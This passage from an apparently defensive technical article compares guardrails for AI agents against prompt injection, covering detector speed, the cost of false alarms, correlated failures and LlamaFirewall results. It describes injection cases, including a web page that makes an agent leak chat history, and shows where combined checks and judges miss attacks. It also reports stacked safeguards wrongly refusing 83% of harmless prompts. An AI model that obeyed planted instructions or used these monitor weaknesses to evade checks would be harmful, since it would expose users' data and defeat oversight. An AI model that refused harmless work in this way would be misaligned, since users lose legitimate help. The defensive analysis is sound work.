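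Google also searched Common Crawl, in a study published in April 2026, and had the same difficulty. It used patterns to find candidates, classified them with Gemini, and then had people review the results. Most of what remained was pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, or instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A small number of pages tried to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments and were unlikely to work. Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish an overall rate, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media.

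The security company Forcepoint also looked for injections on the web. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which suggests that attackers share tools.

These figures don't transfer to email, because an attacker can send hostile messages to a chosen inbox instead of waiting for an agent to visit a web page. A company's public support address could therefore receive injections far more often than they appear on ordinary web pages.

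### Blocking or warning

If the detector in the example drops every result it flags, the agent loses about 55 harmless results for each injection stopped. If a person spends a minute reviewing each flagged result, the reviews take more than eight hours. Warning the model avoids both the lost results and the review time, but leaves a real injection in place.

Requiring approval only for sensitive actions that follow an alarm causes far fewer interruptions than reviewing every alarm. If one in 20 of the 500 false alarms is followed by an attempt to send something outside the company, people receive about 25 approval requests.

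Automatic blocking makes more sense when the agent can easily do without the result, such as one page among many search results, or when the result comes from a source where injections are common. A developer could therefore use a stricter threshold for mail from strangers than for the company's own records.

### How long checks take

Fixed rules take almost no time to run. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a system with three levels of checks, measured less than a millisecond for its rules. Starting a check can take longer than running it. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) measured 67.6 milliseconds for a complete command-line hook, most of it spent starting a new process.

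A language model takes longer because it has to read the action and write a verdict. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), the judge took 1.57 seconds per step, and the agent took 3.75 seconds. Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds in the same test but returned only "safe" or "unsafe". The slower judge also gave a reason and could ask the user a question. The table also includes *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a model to judge individual steps, and *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which combines fixed checks with a judge.

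| Type of check | Measured in | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | *Parallax* | Under 1 ms per action |
| Small classifier on a laptop processor | *AgentRedBench* | 39 ms per tool result |
| Command-line hook without a language model | *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* | 67.6 ms per tool call |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | *SAFETY SENTRY* | 0.15 s per step |
| Model trained to judge steps | *StepGuard* | 0.6 s per tool call |
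| General model as judge | *Agent-Sentry* | 1.2 s per decision |
| Judge that gives a reason | *SAFETY SENTRY* | 1.57 s per step |
| General model as judge | *Parallax* | 2.1 s per action |

The tests used different hardware, so small differences in speed mean little. A poor set-up can also cancel a small model's speed advantage. The classifier in *Parallax* took 1.9 seconds, nearly as long as the language model, because of start-up overhead in the software that ran it. Such classifiers normally take 10 to 50 milliseconds.

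Systems that call a model several times are slower still. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents that act in simulated physical environments. Rules alone added almost no delay, and safety models that needed one call per check added less than a second per task. Three systems that used several model calls or longer reasoning added 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

### How many checks to run

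The number of checks can matter more than the speed of each one. When StepGuard inspected every tool call on AgentDojo, it ran about four times per task and added 2.53 seconds, or 7 per cent of the total time. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that checks what a coding agent's tools do on the computer while they run. The system called a model 7.8 times per task. This increased the time from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 38 per cent, or $0.0036.

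Another system, AgentSentinel, made 63.7 model calls per task in the same test, increasing time by 356 per cent and cost by 364 per cent. It made eight times as many calls as AgentBouncer, though each added only about half as much time.

A developer can save time by limiting slow checks to tools that can do harm. The AWS hook also lets a developer attach a different guardrail to each group of tools. A developer can instead run fast checks everywhere and use a judge for the few actions they don't settle. Agent-Sentry sends 3.1 per cent of decisions to its judge, which adds 0.073 seconds to an average run, compared with 2.40 seconds if the judge reviews every action. The judge still delays each action it reviews by the full 1.2 seconds.

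In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, the Sanitizer cut input tokens to about half the baseline, but output tokens rose to 2.67 times the baseline. Input tokens presumably fell because the agent had shorter tool results to reread at each step.

### Two ways to combine checks

Suppose a classifier misses 20 per cent of attacks and a judge misses 10 per cent. Each wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless items, and their errors are independent. The result depends on whether the judge sees everything or only what the classifier flags:

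| Arrangement | Attacks missed | Harmless items stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 20% | 1% |
| Judge alone | 10% | 1% |
| Both check everything, and either can block | 2% | About 2% |
| Judge reviews only flagged items and makes the final decision | 28% | 0.01% |

If either check can block, an attack has to get past both, but the false alarms from both add up. If the judge reviews only flagged items, it removes most false alarms, but it never sees the 20 per cent of attacks that the classifier missed and wrongly clears another 8 per cent. Claude Code's two-stage classifier also raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

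Reviewing only flagged items can still be worthwhile when attacks are rare. In the earlier example, a judge with these error rates would reduce the 509 alarms to about 13, of which 8 would be real. In practice it would probably clear fewer false alarms, because the classifier and the judge may misclassify the same harmless text. The classifier should flag text readily, since the judge can clear false alarms but never sees the attacks that the classifier misses.

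### When checks make the same mistakes

The miss rate of 2 per cent holds only if the errors are independent. If every attack that the judge misses also gets past the classifier, the pair misses 10 per cent, and adding the classifier gains nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two checks with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

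Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses on the same inputs. With miss rates of 20 and 10 per cent, the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.12ρ, so even a moderate correlation of 0.3 raises it from 2 to 5.6 per cent.

Two checks that read the same text tend to make the same mistakes because some attacks are hard for any reader to recognise. If a planted request looks like ordinary office mail, it gives a classifier or a language model little evidence of an attack. An attacker who rewords the message also changes the input to both checks.

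Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested combinations of checks on 560 agent actions that a check should stop. AgentTrust's rules missed 13.4 per cent of these actions and one judge missed 10.5 per cent. Together they missed 1.3 per cent, about what would be expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5 per cent missed 5.2 per cent together, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

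The rules and the language-model judges all check the text of the action, but the two methods failed on different actions. Rules look for fixed patterns, while the judges assess meaning. Using judges from different companies gave no clear advantage.

A check's own accuracy also doesn't show how much it adds to other checks. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the miss rate of the full rule set fell from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, counting requests for human review as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. Independence from other checks doesn't make up for poor accuracy either, and the original rules had a miss rate of 52.9 per cent on one collection of unfamiliar actions.

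Yang didn't test against an adaptive attacker, and he says the test doesn't establish that rules and judges fail independently. An attacker who knows the rules could write an action that none of them covers, then look for a version that also misleads the judge.

Munirathinam tried a limited adaptive attack on a group of detectors. Shortening the hostile text defeated the writing-style detector in all 20 cases, but the full group still caught all 20, and caught 14 without its trained classifier. The attack targeted only one detector, so the test shows the value of combining different detectors, but not how well the group would work against someone trying to evade them all.

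Adding layers can also do more harm than good. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven jailbreak safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model. One safety classifier reduced the attack success rate from 74 to 3 per cent, while five of the other six made no measurable difference. All seven together wrongly refused 83 per cent of harmless test prompts, more than the 60 per cent predicted from testing them separately. Some of these prompts were chosen to provoke refusals, so ordinary users would probably see a lower rate.

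### LlamaFirewall

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) tested two checks that read different parts of an agent's run. LlamaFirewall is an open-source set of guardrails that Meta released and uses in production. Its detector, PromptGuard 2, is a small classifier that scans user messages and tool results for typical jailbreak wording. Its judge, AlignmentCheck, is a language model that compares each action with the user's request. AlignmentCheck reads the agent's reasoning and tool calls but not the tool results, so text planted in a tool result can reach the judge only if the agent repeats it.

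In one published example, the user asks the agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. AlignmentCheck allows a visit to the first person's site, then flags a visit to an unrelated site. These two decisions took 0.86 and 1.49 seconds. By comparison, the larger version of PromptGuard 2 takes 0.09 seconds to check about a page of text on a data-centre processor.

The team used saved AgentDojo runs from ten models, with and without attacks, and passed the messages through the guardrails one at a time. If a guardrail flagged any message, the team counted the attack as stopped or, in a run without an attack, the task as failed.

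| Guardrails | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

PromptGuard 2 alone let through 43 per cent of the attacks that succeeded without defences, and AlignmentCheck alone let through 16 per cent. If their errors had been independent, the attack success rate with both would have been about 1.2 per cent. If their errors had overlapped completely, the rate would have stayed at the 2.9 per cent measured with AlignmentCheck alone. The actual rate was 1.75 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16 between their errors, so combining them gave most of the benefit that independent errors would have given.

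AlignmentCheck caused most of the loss in utility. Adding PromptGuard 2 to it reduced utility by only another 0.4 percentage points and stopped about 40 per cent of the remaining attacks. A developer who already runs AlignmentCheck therefore gains a lot from adding PromptGuard 2, with little extra delay. The model used for AlignmentCheck also matters, because smaller Llama models blocked attacks too but severely reduced utility.

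Replaying saved runs can overstate both how well a check stops attacks and how much its false alarms disrupt tasks. The team counted an attack as stopped even if the alarm came after a harmful step, such as sending an email, that a live agent would already have taken. A live agent might also recover from a false alarm and finish the task, which a saved run can't do. The tests used only models from 2024 or earlier and one type of attack. Chennabasappa and colleagues themselves warn that PromptGuard 2 may not be enough against more varied attacks.

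Later outside tests, described in earlier sections, evaluated Meta's Prompt Guard detectors without the judge. One of those detectors barely reduced attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

AlignmentCheck may also have less text to check with current models. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google encrypt the reasoning their models return. The judge can then use only the agent's visible messages and tool calls, though in the website example the tool calls were enough.

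### Which check suits which event

AWS suggests a full guardrail for user input, a lighter check with rules for the specific tool before each call, and a check for unwanted content on results from outside. That is a reasonable starting point, but a tool call that sends money or data needs more, because it may be the last chance to prevent the harm. The evidence so far supports the following choices:

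| Event | Main risk | Starting point | If more is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message | Jailbreak | Classifier | A model that reads the whole conversation |
| Model request | Hostile tool description | A reviewed list of tools | Refuse tools whose descriptions have changed since the review |
| Tool result from outside | Injection | Small classifier with very few false alarms | Extract only the expected data, or tighten the rules after an alarm |
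| Tool call that only reads | Leaking data through a web address or search | Fixed rules on locations and addresses | Judge for unfamiliar destinations |
| Tool call that sends, pays or deletes | Irreversible harm | Fixed rules on the arguments | Judge for unclear cases, and a person for the most serious |
| Final answer | Forbidden content or manipulated advice | Output classifier | Compare the answer with the user's request |

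Tools that only read still need some rules. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe an AI travel agent that can request web pages. A hostile page contains an instruction to put the user's chat history into the address of the next request, so the agent sends the data to the attacker just by reading a page.

In the mailbox example, pairing a classifier on incoming messages with a fixed rule on who can receive outgoing ones would be sensible, because rewording the planted message could defeat the classifier but not the rule.

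### What to leave to other measures

Hooks can't catch every harmful action, so a developer also has to limit the damage a missed attack can do. Willison relays advice to run unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restrict their network access and keep login keys and cloud credentials out of their reach. If an injection gets a malicious script past every check, the script has no keys to steal and few places to send data.

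AWS treats narrow tool permissions as a prerequisite for its hook. An agent that only summarises mail doesn't need a tool for sending it, and without that tool no planted message could make it forward the payroll file. Narrowing permissions adds no delay or false alarms, but it doesn't help an agent whose job includes sending email.

A more thorough design, such as CaMeL, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's steps. It is much slower because it repeatedly calls a model to write and revise code for the plan. Li and colleagues measured 81.7 seconds per task with CaMeL, compared with 6.3 seconds for an undefended agent and 9.5 seconds with PromptArmor.
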